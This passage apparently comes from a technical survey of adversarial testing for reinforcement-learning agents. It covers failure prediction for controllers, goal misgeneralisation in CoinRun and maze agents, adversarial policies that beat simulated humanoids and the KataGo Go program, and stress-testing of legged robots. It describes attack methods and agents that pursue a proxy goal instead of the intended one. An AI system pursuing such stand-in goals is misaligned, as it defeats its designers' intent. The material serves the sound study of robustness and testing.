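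Missing a failure region matters less when that region is unlikely. If the sampler in the example had covered B and missed A, the estimate would have been 0.0001, only 9% too low. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) argues for this reason that the usual requirement to cover every important region is too strict when the missed region is much less likely than the others. That is fair, but the tester has to know that the missed region is the unlikely one.

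### Do weak and strong controllers fail alike?

A predictor trained on weak versions of a controller can find the final version's failures only if the weak versions fail in similar situations. Uesato and colleagues acknowledged this, and later researchers have tested it more directly.

In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) took situations from the training logs of three controllers and ran each controller's final version in those situations. The tasks were parking a car, keeping a humanoid upright and steering a small car by camera. Their counts imply the following failure rates for the final versions.

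| Task | Situations in which an earlier version failed | Situations in which an earlier version succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Parking | 40% | 0.5% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 4% |
| Driving | 62% | 6% |

If an earlier version of a controller failed from a given start, a later version is therefore much more likely to fail from it too, roughly ten times as likely in two of the tasks and about 90 times as likely in parking. But more than half of the final humanoid's failures came from starts that an earlier version had survived. Some of these differences between versions are noise, because the researchers ran each situation only once and a simulation with random elements can end differently on a second run.

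*Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models* (Biagiola and Tonella, 2023) also reports mixed results. Biagiola and Tonella gave each search method 100 tries at similar tasks. Random testing found about one failure in each. The method of Uesato and colleagues found 13 in parking and 5 in driving, but only about one with the humanoid, which is no clear improvement on random testing, whereas the original study reported a 3,100-fold gain. The smaller log may explain part of the difference, since it covered fewer than 7,000 humanoid episodes, compared with 200,000 in the earlier study. Biagiola and Tonella did better by starting from logged failures and repeatedly altering them to raise the predicted probability of failure. A genetic algorithm, which also recombines parts of promising situations, found 27 failures in parking, 4 with the humanoid and 42 in driving.

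They then trained controllers in easier settings, which left few useful failures in the logs. Replaying those failures was no better than random testing in the parking and humanoid tasks. A predictor trained on near misses still worked. It used measures such as how far the car had strayed from the centre of the road, and found 3, 12 and 10 failures in the three tasks, while replay found at most 2. After more training on the failures from the main experiments, the controllers learned to handle all of them, so those failures came from weaknesses in the controllers, not from impossible situations.

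A search that starts from known failures may find them again, which can make its failure count misleadingly high. When Xu and colleagues used a genetic algorithm on the driving task, about 33 of the 37 failures it found per run were exact copies of logged ones. They therefore counted only new failures. Their predictor is a world model, a network that learns from the log how an episode unfolds step by step and can then simulate the outcome of an untried start. With 50 real simulator runs, their best searches found on average 14.5 new failures in parking, 21.5 with the humanoid and 12.2 in driving. Random testing found fewer than one in parking and driving and at most four with the humanoid. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025) addresses the repetition by rewarding the search both for finding likely failures and for finding situations that differ from one another.

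### Mazes that defeat good navigators

Different controllers can also share failures. *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis* (Ruderman, Everett and colleagues, 2019) studied policies that navigate three-dimensional mazes from a first-person view. On average, these policies performed as well as people. The researchers altered the mazes step by step, guided by how badly a policy did in them, and found mazes in which it failed to reach the goal at all. Some of these mazes were surprisingly simple, and other policies failed in them too, including some with a very different network design.

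That transfer suggests that the cause lies outside any single network, most likely in the mazes all the policies trained on. Biagiola and Tonella point out that the search produced mazes that could not have occurred in training. The failures therefore can't be used to estimate the failure rate on ordinary mazes, but they show that the policies had a gap in what they learned that wasn't visible in their good average performance.

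### Agents that learn the wrong goal

The policies in those mazes failed to reach the goal, but a policy can also fail by reliably reaching the wrong destination. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a policy on CoinRun, a video game in which a character passes enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the character usually ran past it and carried on skilfully to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a policy keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a stand-in for the goal its designers rewarded.

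No failure predictor trained on the log could have found this failure. In every training level, running to the end also meant collecting the coin, so a policy that just ran to the end earned the full reward. Weaker versions would have failed differently, by falling into pits or being killed by enemies.

An average score can also hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), which repeats the experiment, the trained policy still got the coin in 59% of levels after the coin had moved. That is only slightly better than the 55.5% achieved by a program that ignores the screen and randomly alternates between moving and jumping to the right.

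Once testers suspect a stand-in goal, they can build levels to identify it. The CoinRun policy might have learned to move right, or to approach the wall that stood behind the coin in training. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. In all 114 episodes in which the character reached the wall, it went straight through and kept going right. Training also produced a second network, the critic, which predicts future reward. Its predictions were highest just in front of the wall, so inferring the policy's goal from them would have led to the wrong explanation.

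In one maze, the policy had learned to reach a yellow line. When researchers made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time, so it had learned the colour more than the shape. In another maze, the policy earned rewards by opening chests with keys, and training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half of them were useless.

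In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the policy to find them anywhere. But in both cases the designers already knew which feature to vary.

### Searching by regret

An adversary that doesn't know the stand-in goal needs another way to recognise a revealing level. A low score won't do, because the adversary could then choose levels that nobody can solve, just as adaptive stress testing tended to return unavoidable crashes. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use regret, the gap between the best achievable score on a level θ and the score of the policy π:

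$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

V is the expected score. Suppose a policy controls a mouse in a maze and always sends it to the top-left corner, where the cheese was in training. If walls seal off the cheese, this policy scores 0, but so would any other, so the regret is 0. If the cheese is in plain view in another corner, a good policy might score 0.9 while this one scores 0. The regret of 0.9 marks the level as worth testing, even if the adversary has no information about where the policy sends the mouse.

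The researchers use such levels for training because ordinary training barely penalises rare failures. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and only one training level in 1,000 has the cheese away from the corner. A policy that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.001 from its average score. An adversary that maximises regret would choose those rare levels every time. The researchers prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also scores within ε of the best possible on any mix of the available levels. The proof assumes that the policy can see the whole level and that the reward is correct on unusual levels.

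In their experiments, the adversary draws levels from the training mix, estimates the current policy's regret on each and keeps the levels with the highest regret. A more advanced version also makes small random edits to the levels it has kept. Ordinary random training produced mice that ran to the corner unless about 10% of training levels had the cheese elsewhere. All the regret-based methods succeeded when only 1% of levels did. When the researchers gave the editing adversary the exact best score for each level, it succeeded in all three of their mazes even with only one revealing level in 100,000.

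The adversary failed when the training mix contained no revealing levels, because its edits never moved the cheese out of the corner. When the researchers allowed edits that could move it out, the adversary succeeded even when starting from a mix with no revealing levels.

The exact best score is rarely available either, so the practical substitute is the highest score the policy has achieved on the level during training. This worked poorly in a maze with keys and chests, where a policy was unlikely to do well on the revealing levels by luck. The estimated best score was then too low, and the regret looked small on the levels where the policy was failing. With this estimate, the editing adversary did worse than ordinary random training. Estimating the best score would be even harder when testing a finished policy, since a mouse that always runs to the corner never gets the score it could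 have had by reaching the cheese. The tester would need a second policy, or another way of solving the maze, to show what score was possible.

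## Games: training an opponent against a fixed policy

In a competitive game, a policy's environment includes another player. An adversary can take that player's place and look for failures using only legal moves. Most game-playing policies learn by self-play, practising against copies or earlier versions of themselves, so throughout training they face an opponent that is trying to win. One might therefore expect the adversary to find few failures.

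Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested that expectation in *Adversarial Policies* by training opponents solely to beat one fixed policy, which they called the victim. Researchers call such an opponent an adversarial policy.

### Freezing the victim

In a two-player game, the next state depends on both players' actions. But once the victim stops learning, its actions follow a fixed rule, and the adversary can treat it as part of the environment, as in adaptive stress testing. Let T be the rule that gives the next state from the current state s, the adversary's action a and the victim's action b. From the adversary's side, the game becomes

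$$T_{\text{adv}}(s, a) = T(s, a, b), \qquad b \sim \pi_{\text{victim}}(\cdot \mid s)$$

A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm can therefore train the adversary. At the end of each episode, the adversary receives a positive reward for a win and a negative reward for a loss or a draw. Training requires many games against the victim but no access to the victim's weights.

Unlike in adaptive stress testing, the adversary's reward has no likelihood term, so training doesn't push it to play like an ordinary opponent. Its win rate therefore doesn't estimate how often the victim fails in normal play.

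Earlier attacks on learned policies added small amounts of noise to the victim's inputs, such as the pixels of a camera image. These attacks require an attacker who can edit the inputs directly. A pedestrian can change a car's camera image by moving, but can't alter arbitrary pixels or make a building disappear. An adversarial policy is limited in the same way, because it affects the victim's observations only through its own actions.

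### Simulated wrestlers and kickers

Gleave and colleagues trained adversaries against policies that other researchers had developed to control simulated bodies in contests such as penalty shootouts and sumo wrestling. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% of the 680 million or more that those policies had spent in self-play.

In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a humanoid blocker and reach a finish line. An ordinary blocker, trained by self-play, stopped the runner in 47% of episodes. The adversary stopped the runner in 86%, even though it never stood up and fell to the ground in a contorted position.

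To find out why, the researchers hid the blocker from the runner. They replaced the blocker's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position and changed nothing else.

| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the runner that can't see it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

The runner did worse against an ordinary blocker when it couldn't see the blocker, but became almost unbeatable when it couldn't see the adversary. The adversary was therefore winning through what the runner observed, since a blocker that won by physical obstruction would have done at least as well against a blind runner. Against the adversary, the runner's policy did worse with more information, which an ideal reasoner never does.

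The adversary's posture was unlike anything in the runner's training. To test whether any unfamiliar opponent would have had the same effect, the researchers tried a blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp. Each won less than 1% of the time in this game. In the penalty shootout, such opponents won as often as 30% to 50% of the time, so unfamiliarity alone explains more of the adversary's success in that game.

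The method worked less well when the adversary had to avoid falling. In sumo between humanoids, a wrestler that falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of episodes while trying to tackle it, but the adversary won only 62% and 45% of episodes against two others, less often than ordinary opponents did. It did poorly in sumo between "ants". Gleave and colleagues connect this to how many of the values the victim observes can be influenced by the adversary, which is 24 for a humanoid and 15 for an ant. But the bodies differ in other ways too, including that an ant has four legs and is harder to topple.

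They also examined the victims' activations, the values that a network computes internally between observation and action. They fitted a statistical model to the activations recorded against a normal opponent, then measured how well it fitted those recorded against the adversary. The fit was much worse, and the activations were usually more spread out. This shows that the adversary put the network into an unfamiliar condition, but not why the network then made the runner fall. The hidden-opponent test was more informative about the victim because they changed one input and traced the failure to it, but it didn't identify which feature of the posture mattered.

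Gleave and colleagues expected that training victims against adversarial policies would make them robust to unfamiliar opponents. But their victims played below human level, and a more capable policy might not have been vulnerable to these attacks. Later experiments on Go tested both ideas.

### A superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. The opponent captures a group by filling all its liberties. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, can't normally be captured, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The game ends when both players pass, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

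KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates each player's chance of winning, and a tree search checks the suggestions by playing them out. Testers measure search in visits per move, roughly the number of positions examined. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) estimate that KataGo surpasses the best human players at 64 visits per move.

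Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, gave their adversary what they call grey-box access. It could run KataGo's network on any position and see the output, but not the weights. In its tree search, the adversary chose its own moves and took the replies from KataGo's network. A new adversary would have lost every game to the full program and learned little, so training began against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose.

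### The first attack and the objections to it

The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo's network playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It claimed one corner and left stones scattered across the rest of the board, which KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed, as if the game were decided. The adversary also passed, which ended the game, and it won on points because the rules in use gave KataGo no credit for areas that still contained enemy stones. Human players would normally agree that such stones were lost and remove them before counting.

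Some Go players dismissed the result for relying on a quirk of the rules, according to *How to Beat Superhuman AIs* (2023), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter. Another weakness was that KataGo had played without search. When KataGo searched with just 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, although a version that used much more compute to simulate KataGo's search in full won 88% of games.

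Wang and colleagues had partial answers to both points. KataGo had trained under those rules and was set to use them, and the researchers estimated that even without search it played about as well as a top-100 European player. In a more persuasive new experiment, they barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer affect the result. The patched program was about as strong as before, and the first adversary lost all 1,000 games against it. They then trained a new adversary against the patched program.

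| KataGo's visits per move | Games | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search, patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096, patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096, unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million, unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million, unpatched | 50 | 72% |

None of these wins used the passing trick. The last figure is imprecise, since 36 wins in 50 games are compatible with a true win rate from about 58% to 84%. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so search is not a practical defence. The attack did take much more compute than the first one, about 14% of the amount used to train KataGo.

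The adversary was still a bad Go player. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, reports that Tony Wang, a novice and one of the researchers, beat it convincingly. The page adds that the test was imperfect because the adversary's search assumed that its opponent would play like KataGo. Still, if Go skill were a single scale, a program that lost to a beginner couldn't have beaten KataGo, which beats professionals, so the adversary must have been exploiting a specific weakness.

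### Groups that form a loop

The adversary gets KataGo to build a large group that forms a closed loop around some of the adversary's stones, then surrounds the group and captures it. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. This estimate often falls only one move before the capture, when the group is already lost.

Other programs misjudge such groups too. Without further training, the adversary used the same method to win 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. In the online discussion *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, one participant at first took these low rates as a sign that the problem was confined to KataGo. A member of the attack team replied that a person who won 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked player would rank among the top 250, whereas this adversary lost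 to a weak amateur. David Wu, who created KataGo, said he had shown such positions to several independently trained programs and all had badly misjudged them. He thought the adversary won less often against other programs mainly because it had practised only against KataGo.

People can also carry out the attack. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time on a public server, without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Some of his games were against KataGo at 100,000 visits rather than 10 million, but the researchers considered it superhuman at about 128. Other players have since reproduced the attack against several programs.

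This is the best evidence in the Go work that people can learn something about a policy from its failures. Pelrine couldn't have won by memorising moves, because his opponents didn't repeat the same games. He had to learn what kind of position KataGo evaluates wrongly and how to bring it about. Still, one expert's success is not a controlled study of whether failures help people understand a policy. Other researchers have attempted such studies.

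### Why a loop causes trouble

Wu offered an explanation in the same discussion. KataGo's network was mainly convolutional, so most layers passed information only between neighbouring points on the board. To count a group's liberties, the network could pass a running total from stone to stone. For example, a stone that receives a count of three from its eastern neighbour and has one liberty of its own passes four to the west.

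This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree, but on a loop the total can travel back to where it started and count the same liberties again. Suppose a ring of stones has three liberties. The total is 3 after one circuit, 6 after two and 9 after three, so the group looks safe when it is close to capture. To avoid the error, the network would have to track which stones the total already includes. Wu estimated that large, vulnerable loops occur in fewer than one game in a thousand, so self-play does little to train the network in this more complicated method.

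Wu had tested part of this by editing positions. When he broke the loop but kept the inner stones surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. It didn't matter whether most of the liberties lay outside the loop or were shared with the stones inside. These edits are strong evidence that the loop itself triggers the error, but they don't show that the network counts the way he described. He was just over 70% confident in the general explanation.

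Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on two positions that differed by one stone, so that a group formed a complete loop in one and had a gap in the other. The activations were similar up to layer 25, but at layer 26 a few channels (groups of values that cover the whole board) differed sharply. The same channels stood out when they compared the original network with a version that KataGo's developers had trained on looped groups. These channels are a good place to look for the cause of the failure, but the comparisons don't show what they compute.

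In comments on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu later suggested that eyes would be easier to study than liberties. He wrote that the same misjudgement seemed to happen with eyes. A network that counted one partial eye several times round a loop would evaluate the group as having two eyes and being impossible to capture. The effect of extra liberties depends on the surrounding fight, whereas two eyes almost always make a group safe, so an error in counting eyes should be easier to recognise. The post itself traced how Leela Zero's network handles a different tactic, the ladder, to a small set of components, and didn't examine the loop attack.

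### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developers began training against the attack in December 2022. At first, 0.08% of self-play games started from positions with a looped group, and the share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary lost all 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary more training, and it won 47% of games against the same network at 4,096 visits, again by capturing a looped group.

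Tseng and colleagues attacked newer versions of KataGo and tried two defences of their own. The first alternated attack and retraining for nine rounds, a procedure other researchers have also applied to a walking robot. The second replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, in which a single layer can pass information between any two points on the board. The table shows how well loop-capturing adversaries did against each victim. The 27% figure comes from the researchers' summary, *Beyond the Board*.

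| Victim | Visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversaries had different amounts of training and the victims differ in strength, so the rows don't rank the defences. The transformer needed about 32,768 visits to reach the level of the best human players.

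Retraining helped against attacks the victim had already trained against. In each round, the new victim quickly learned to beat the latest adversary more than 95% of the time at 256 visits, and it usually beat all the earlier ones too. The researchers then trained a new adversary against the final victim, starting from an early version of their original attacker and using less than 5% of the victim's training compute. This adversary won 81% of games at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. So the defence made some attacks harder without removing the weakness. The researchers also had too few attacks to train on, because finding new ones took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them.

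The successful attacks differ in the size of the loop, its place on the board and the shape of the stones inside. Human players hardly notice these differences and don't find one version harder to counter than another. The networks apparently don't treat the attacks as instances of one pattern. Commenting on *Beyond the Board*, Wu noted that the number of possible looped fights is enormous, because they can vary in liberties, eye size, nearby groups and much else. Once an adversary finds one winning version, its training does little to push it towards others, so each attack reveals only one or two of the flaws.

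The transformer's losses count against one part of Wu's explanation. Its layers aren't limited to passing information between neighbours, yet it lost to an adversary that Tseng and colleagues had further trained against it. At 512 visits, it also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never played it. Tseng and colleagues concluded that convolution isn't the cause. They suspected self-play instead, because an opponent with the same weakness may never exploit it. That fits the other part of Wu's explanation, that loops are too rare in self-play for the network to learn them properly. A transformer could represent a correct count but may learn a shortcut that works in nearly every game. Architecture may still affect how severe the problem is. Tseng and colleagues report that the hybrid network in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), which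 combines the two designs, was more robust than a convolutional one on a set of looped positions, though still vulnerable.

### A failure with a clearer explanation

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that uses no loop and instead exploits the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier board position. The adversary arranges its stones so that KataGo needlessly lets it capture two stones. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the rule forbids it, so an adversary group that had seemed dead survives. This "gift attack" won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Training the adversary took 6% of the compute used to train the victim.

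The mistake is odd because KataGo's inputs mark the moves that superko forbids. Wu found that the network's raw predictions in these positions stayed the same when he changed which version of the rule was in force, so the network ignores the rule in positions where the rule decides the game. Wu's best guess is that the same shape is common in ordinary games, where the rule almost never matters and giving up the stones does no harm. Extra search corrects this error more easily than it corrects the misjudged loops because the damage is only two or three moves away.

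As with the hidden blocker, the useful evidence came from changing one input and checking the output. The adversary produced the position, but its win rate alone would not have shown that the network was ignoring a rule.

### Where the weakness stands

In Go Magic's undated interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu said that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the looped positions it used to get wrong. He still considered the underlying problem unsolved. He said that adding examples by hand fixes most cases, but the network will still misjudge some unusual combination of a large loop and a complicated fight. He also said that researchers aren't entirely sure why networks make this mistake, whereas people usually grasp the idea after a few examples.

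KataGo has since become stronger. Its training log records powerful new networks in March and April 2026, and the project released transformer-based networks that summer. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in its announcement *Transformers are here* that these misread complicated fights less often. The attacks by Wang, Tseng and their colleagues all targeted earlier networks, so their win rates don't apply to the new ones. But greater strength is weak evidence of safety, since KataGo was already far better than any human when the first adversaries beat it, and a transformer has already lost to this attack. Scientific American quotes Wu as saying that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

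### Searching for many weaknesses at once

*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) describes MADRID, a search designed to avoid finding the same weakness repeatedly. It was applied to TiZero, which plays simulated eleven-a-side football and had trained for 45 days on a large computing cluster. MADRID changes where the players and the ball start, instead of training an opponent, and looks for starts from which TiZero does worse than some other policy would.

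The other policies serve as references. There were 51 of them: 48 versions of TiZero saved during training and three simple hand-written bots. From each start, the researchers ran one episode in which a reference policy played against TiZero and another in which TiZero took the reference's place and so played against itself. An episode scored 1 if the first team got a goal, −1 if it conceded one and 0 if neither happened within 128 steps. The estimated regret is

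$$\widetilde{\text{Regret}} = V(\text{reference}, \text{TiZero}) - V(\text{TiZero}, \text{TiZero})$$

with each value averaged over four repetitions. If the reference team always scored from a given start and TiZero never did, the regret would be 1. If TiZero also conceded every time, it would be 2. The highest value that the researchers mention is 1.75.

To get variety, MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to where the ball starts, and keeps a separate grid for each reference policy. That makes 8,160 slots, each of which stores the start with the highest regret found so far. The search picks a stored start, shifts the players and the ball slightly, and estimates the new regret. It then stores the new start in the slot for its ball position if that slot is empty or holds a start with lower regret. Each start is compared only with the one in its slot, so a single severe weakness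 can't displace those found elsewhere on the pitch.

On random starts, TiZero did slightly better than the references on average. On the starts that MADRID found, a supposedly weaker policy outperformed TiZero about 90% of the time, and the reference team scored in about 70% of cases. These figures probably overstate the search's success somewhat, because a slot keeps the highest of many noisy estimates, which is sometimes high only by chance.

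The researchers then watched how play unfolded from the starts with the highest regret. TiZero often passed to players who were clearly offside, which gives the other team a free kick. It shot from narrow angles when a few more steps would have given it a better view of goal, and it tended not to pass to better-placed teammates. Sometimes it shot into its own goal. Its defenders always sprinted and tried to block opponents instead of tackling them, so an attacker who moved slowly with the ball could walk past three of them and score.

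These descriptions reveal more about the victim than a win rate does. The reference policy shows a better choice from the same start, so an observer can compare the two episodes and see where they diverge. In the slow-attacker case, this comparison points to a plausible cause in TiZero's defensive habits, but it doesn't explain the own goals, which Samvelyan and colleagues call inexplicable. MADRID's grid records where the ball was and which reference policy did better, but not the cause of each failure, so people had to work out that episodes from different parts of the pitch showed the same misunderstanding of offside.

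The method can find only mistakes that at least one reference policy avoids. Later versions of TiZero exposed larger regrets than earlier ones, so stronger references would probably reveal more. But 48 of the 51 references came from the same training run as the victim, and a mistake that all 48 made would produce no regret unless one of the three bots avoided it. In Go, independently trained programs all misjudged looped groups, so a search that used older versions of KataGo as its references could easily have missed that weakness.

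## A walking robot: varying what the adversary may do

The rules of Go settle what an adversary may do on the board, but testers of a walking robot have to decide this themselves. Their decision affects which failures they find. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) gave adversaries different powers over ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 50 kilograms, and recorded what each adversary achieved.

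They attacked two learned controllers. The simpler one is a small network that senses the robot's joints and motion but not the ground. The stronger one also measures the height of the ground around the robot and keeps a memory of recent steps. The winning team in an underground robotics contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, had used this stronger controller, and it rarely fails in the field.

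### Three kinds of disturbance

The adversary could give the robot bad walking commands, add errors to the robot's estimate of its own orientation, or push it. Against the stronger controller, the adversary had to stay within these limits.

| Disturbance | Largest value |
|---|---|
| Commands | 0.5 metres per second along each axis, 0.5 radians per second of turn |
| Orientation error | 3 degrees in roll, pitch and yaw |
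| Pushes on the feet | 15 newtons along each axis |

Fifteen newtons is roughly the weight of a large bottle of water. The adversary also couldn't change a disturbance by more than a tenth of its maximum every 0.02 seconds, so a disturbance took at least 0.2 seconds to go from zero to its maximum.

The researchers based the limits on experience with robots in the field and, for the orientation error, on a measurement. They compared the robot's orientation estimate with motion-capture data while it walked on a flat indoor floor, and the error peaked at almost 3 degrees. They left out joint-sensor errors, which are negligible on modern robots.

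### Rewarding a fall

As in adaptive stress testing, reinforcement learning trains the adversary. But the reward contains no likelihood. The adversary loses one point for every step on which the robot is still up, so it scores best by causing a fall quickly. Ignoring the discount on later steps, a fall after 70 steps costs it 70 points, and an episode in which the robot survives for 1,000 steps costs 1,000. Small extra rewards for tilting the body, shaking it and overloading the joints guide the training before the first fall, much as a margin does. The full objective is

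$$\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\left(-\mathbb{1}\{\text{robot still up}\} + r_t\right)\right] \;-\; \lambda \prod_i \lVert \theta_i \rVert_\infty$$

where γ is the discount, r_t stands for the extra rewards and θ_i for the weights in layer i of the adversary's network.

The last term is a smoothness penalty, weighted by the constant λ. Without it, the adversary learned to flip the orientation error rapidly between its two extremes, which real estimation errors don't do. The norm of each layer limits how much that layer can magnify a change in its input, and the product of the norms limits how much the whole network can. If three layers have norms of 2, 3 and 1.5, the product is 9, so when no observation changes by more than 0.01, no disturbance changes by more than 0.09. The penalty makes the disturbances more realistic, but it doesn't measure how often they would occur.

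### Standard tests, volunteers and a trained adversary

Shi and colleagues first compared the adversary with four standard push tests. In simulation, the robot walked forward on flat ground under the simple controller while forces of up to 100 newtons per axis acted on its body. One test applied a constant random push, and another a random push that changed every two seconds. A third pushed at full force, changing direction every two seconds, and the last gave a single shove lasting 0.2 seconds. None caused a fall in 1,000 trials. The trained adversary, under the same force limit, made the robot fall every time.

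The two results are compatible. By the 3/n rule, a failure rate as high as 0.3% is still plausible after 1,000 trials without a failure, and that rate applies only to pushes drawn at random in the same way. The adversary could observe the robot and choose each push to suit the robot's current state, so it didn't need more force than the random pushes.

The researchers trained another controller under random forces of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. An adversary with the same maximum force still made this controller fall, but it needed stronger pushes than it did against a controller trained without random forces.

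To test whether people could also find the weakness, the researchers recruited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics, taught them the system and gave each five minutes to topple the simple controller in simulation. The volunteers used joysticks to push the body and override the sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded. Against them, the robot stayed up for 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds on average, compared with 1.4 seconds against a trained adversary. To make the comparison fairer, the researchers had withheld the joint readings from this adversary and let it change its disturbances only five times a second, so it didn't win through faster reactions alone. But it had trained before the contest, while the volunteers had only five minutes. The experiment also didn't test whether people would do better after studying the adversary's attacks, as Kellin Pelrine did in Go.

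Fixed tests are still common. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates* (2026) uses a test from a draft industry standard, in which a 500-gram steel ball swings into a standing Unitree Go2, a dog-sized robot. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (2025) reports more than 300 pushes on a real two-legged robot, an average of about 40 in each of eight directions. The robot seemed unusually stable in one direction only because the testers had too little data there. *SafeMind* (2026) reports no failures in four stress tests, including a 50-newton push, each run 200 times.

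Pushes of up to 50 newtons can still be dangerous if an adversary can aim them. In *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) let a trained adversary push a simulated Go2 with up to 50 newtons, at any point on the torso and in any direction. An unprotected controller stayed safe in only 16% of 50 trials. This controller was different from SafeMind's, so the result doesn't show that SafeMind would fail too, but it suggests that a clean record against fixed pushes is weak evidence of safety.

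### Disturbances that work only together

Shi and colleagues trained a separate adversary against the stronger controller for each combination of the three disturbances. The adversaries that could use only commands, only orientation errors or only pushes failed to make the robot fall. All those that combined two or three disturbances succeeded.

An adversary with two kinds of disturbance can do anything that an adversary with one kind can, because it can leave the other at zero. The larger disturbance space therefore contains at least as many failures, though it takes longer to search. A tester who examined each of the three kinds separately would have found no failures and might have approved a controller that falls when two kinds occur together. The results of those three tests also hold only for these limits.

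Experience with real robots supports the emphasis on combinations. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) identified six main causes of falls in experiments with a humanoid: sensor noise, outside forces, slips, trips, delays in the control system, and differences between the robot and the model used in training. They found that these causes rarely act alone. For example, a foot may slip while a command is late. The adversaries of Shi and colleagues could imitate slips and trips by pushing the feet, but they could not delay a signal or alter the robot's mechanics, so they could not find a fall that depends on a delay.

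The terrain also affects how the adversary attacks. On stairs, an adversary that received the height measurements turned the robot towards an edge before toppling it there, while on flat ground it attacked immediately.

The method also found this problem in a controller that was not learned. With commands and orientation errors in the same ranges, it toppled a simulated Unitree A1 that walked under model predictive control, in which a program repeatedly plans the next movements from equations written by engineers.

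### Pushes from one side

In the clearest demonstration of how the disturbance space limits a search, Shi and colleagues first trained an adversary that could push the robot forwards, backwards and to one side, but not to the other. It learned to make the robot fall under the simple controller. They then retrained the controller against this adversary. A new adversary that could push to both sides made the retrained robot fall again, mostly with pushes in the direction the first adversary could not use.

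If the researchers had kept the original limit in the last stage, they could have tested only the side they had just repaired, however good their optimiser. They knew where to look because they had created the gap, but testers of a real system usually don't know which disturbance they have left out.

In a second experiment, the researchers restricted the controller's training instead, exposing it only to pushes within 45 degrees of straight ahead or straight behind. The first adversary toppled the robot by pushing it to one side. After retraining, the robot resisted such pushes but remained weak on the other side, which a second adversary then found. The researchers confirmed the improvement on each side in turn by measuring the smallest constant push that toppled the robot in each direction.

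The researchers describe no restriction on either direction in this experiment, so the first adversary apparently could have found both weaknesses. It found only one because one was enough to earn the reward. Allowing a wider range of disturbances would have closed the gap in the three-stage experiment, but it would not close the gap here. That would take repeated searches or a reward for variety.

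### Trials on the physical robot

A robot might fall in simulation only because the simulator is inaccurate. To check, Shi and colleagues attacked the stronger controller on a real ANYmal walking on flat ground. They couldn't reproduce the simulated pushes accurately, so the adversary set only commands and orientation errors. With errors of up to 3 degrees, the robot lost its balance both in simulation and in reality, and its joints moved similarly in both. They stopped the physical trial just before the robot hit the floor, to avoid damage.

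They then scaled the same orientation errors down to at most 2 degrees, and the robot stayed up both times. This puts the threshold for that attack above 2 degrees, but an adversary trained from the start with a 2-degree limit might find another pattern that makes the robot fall.

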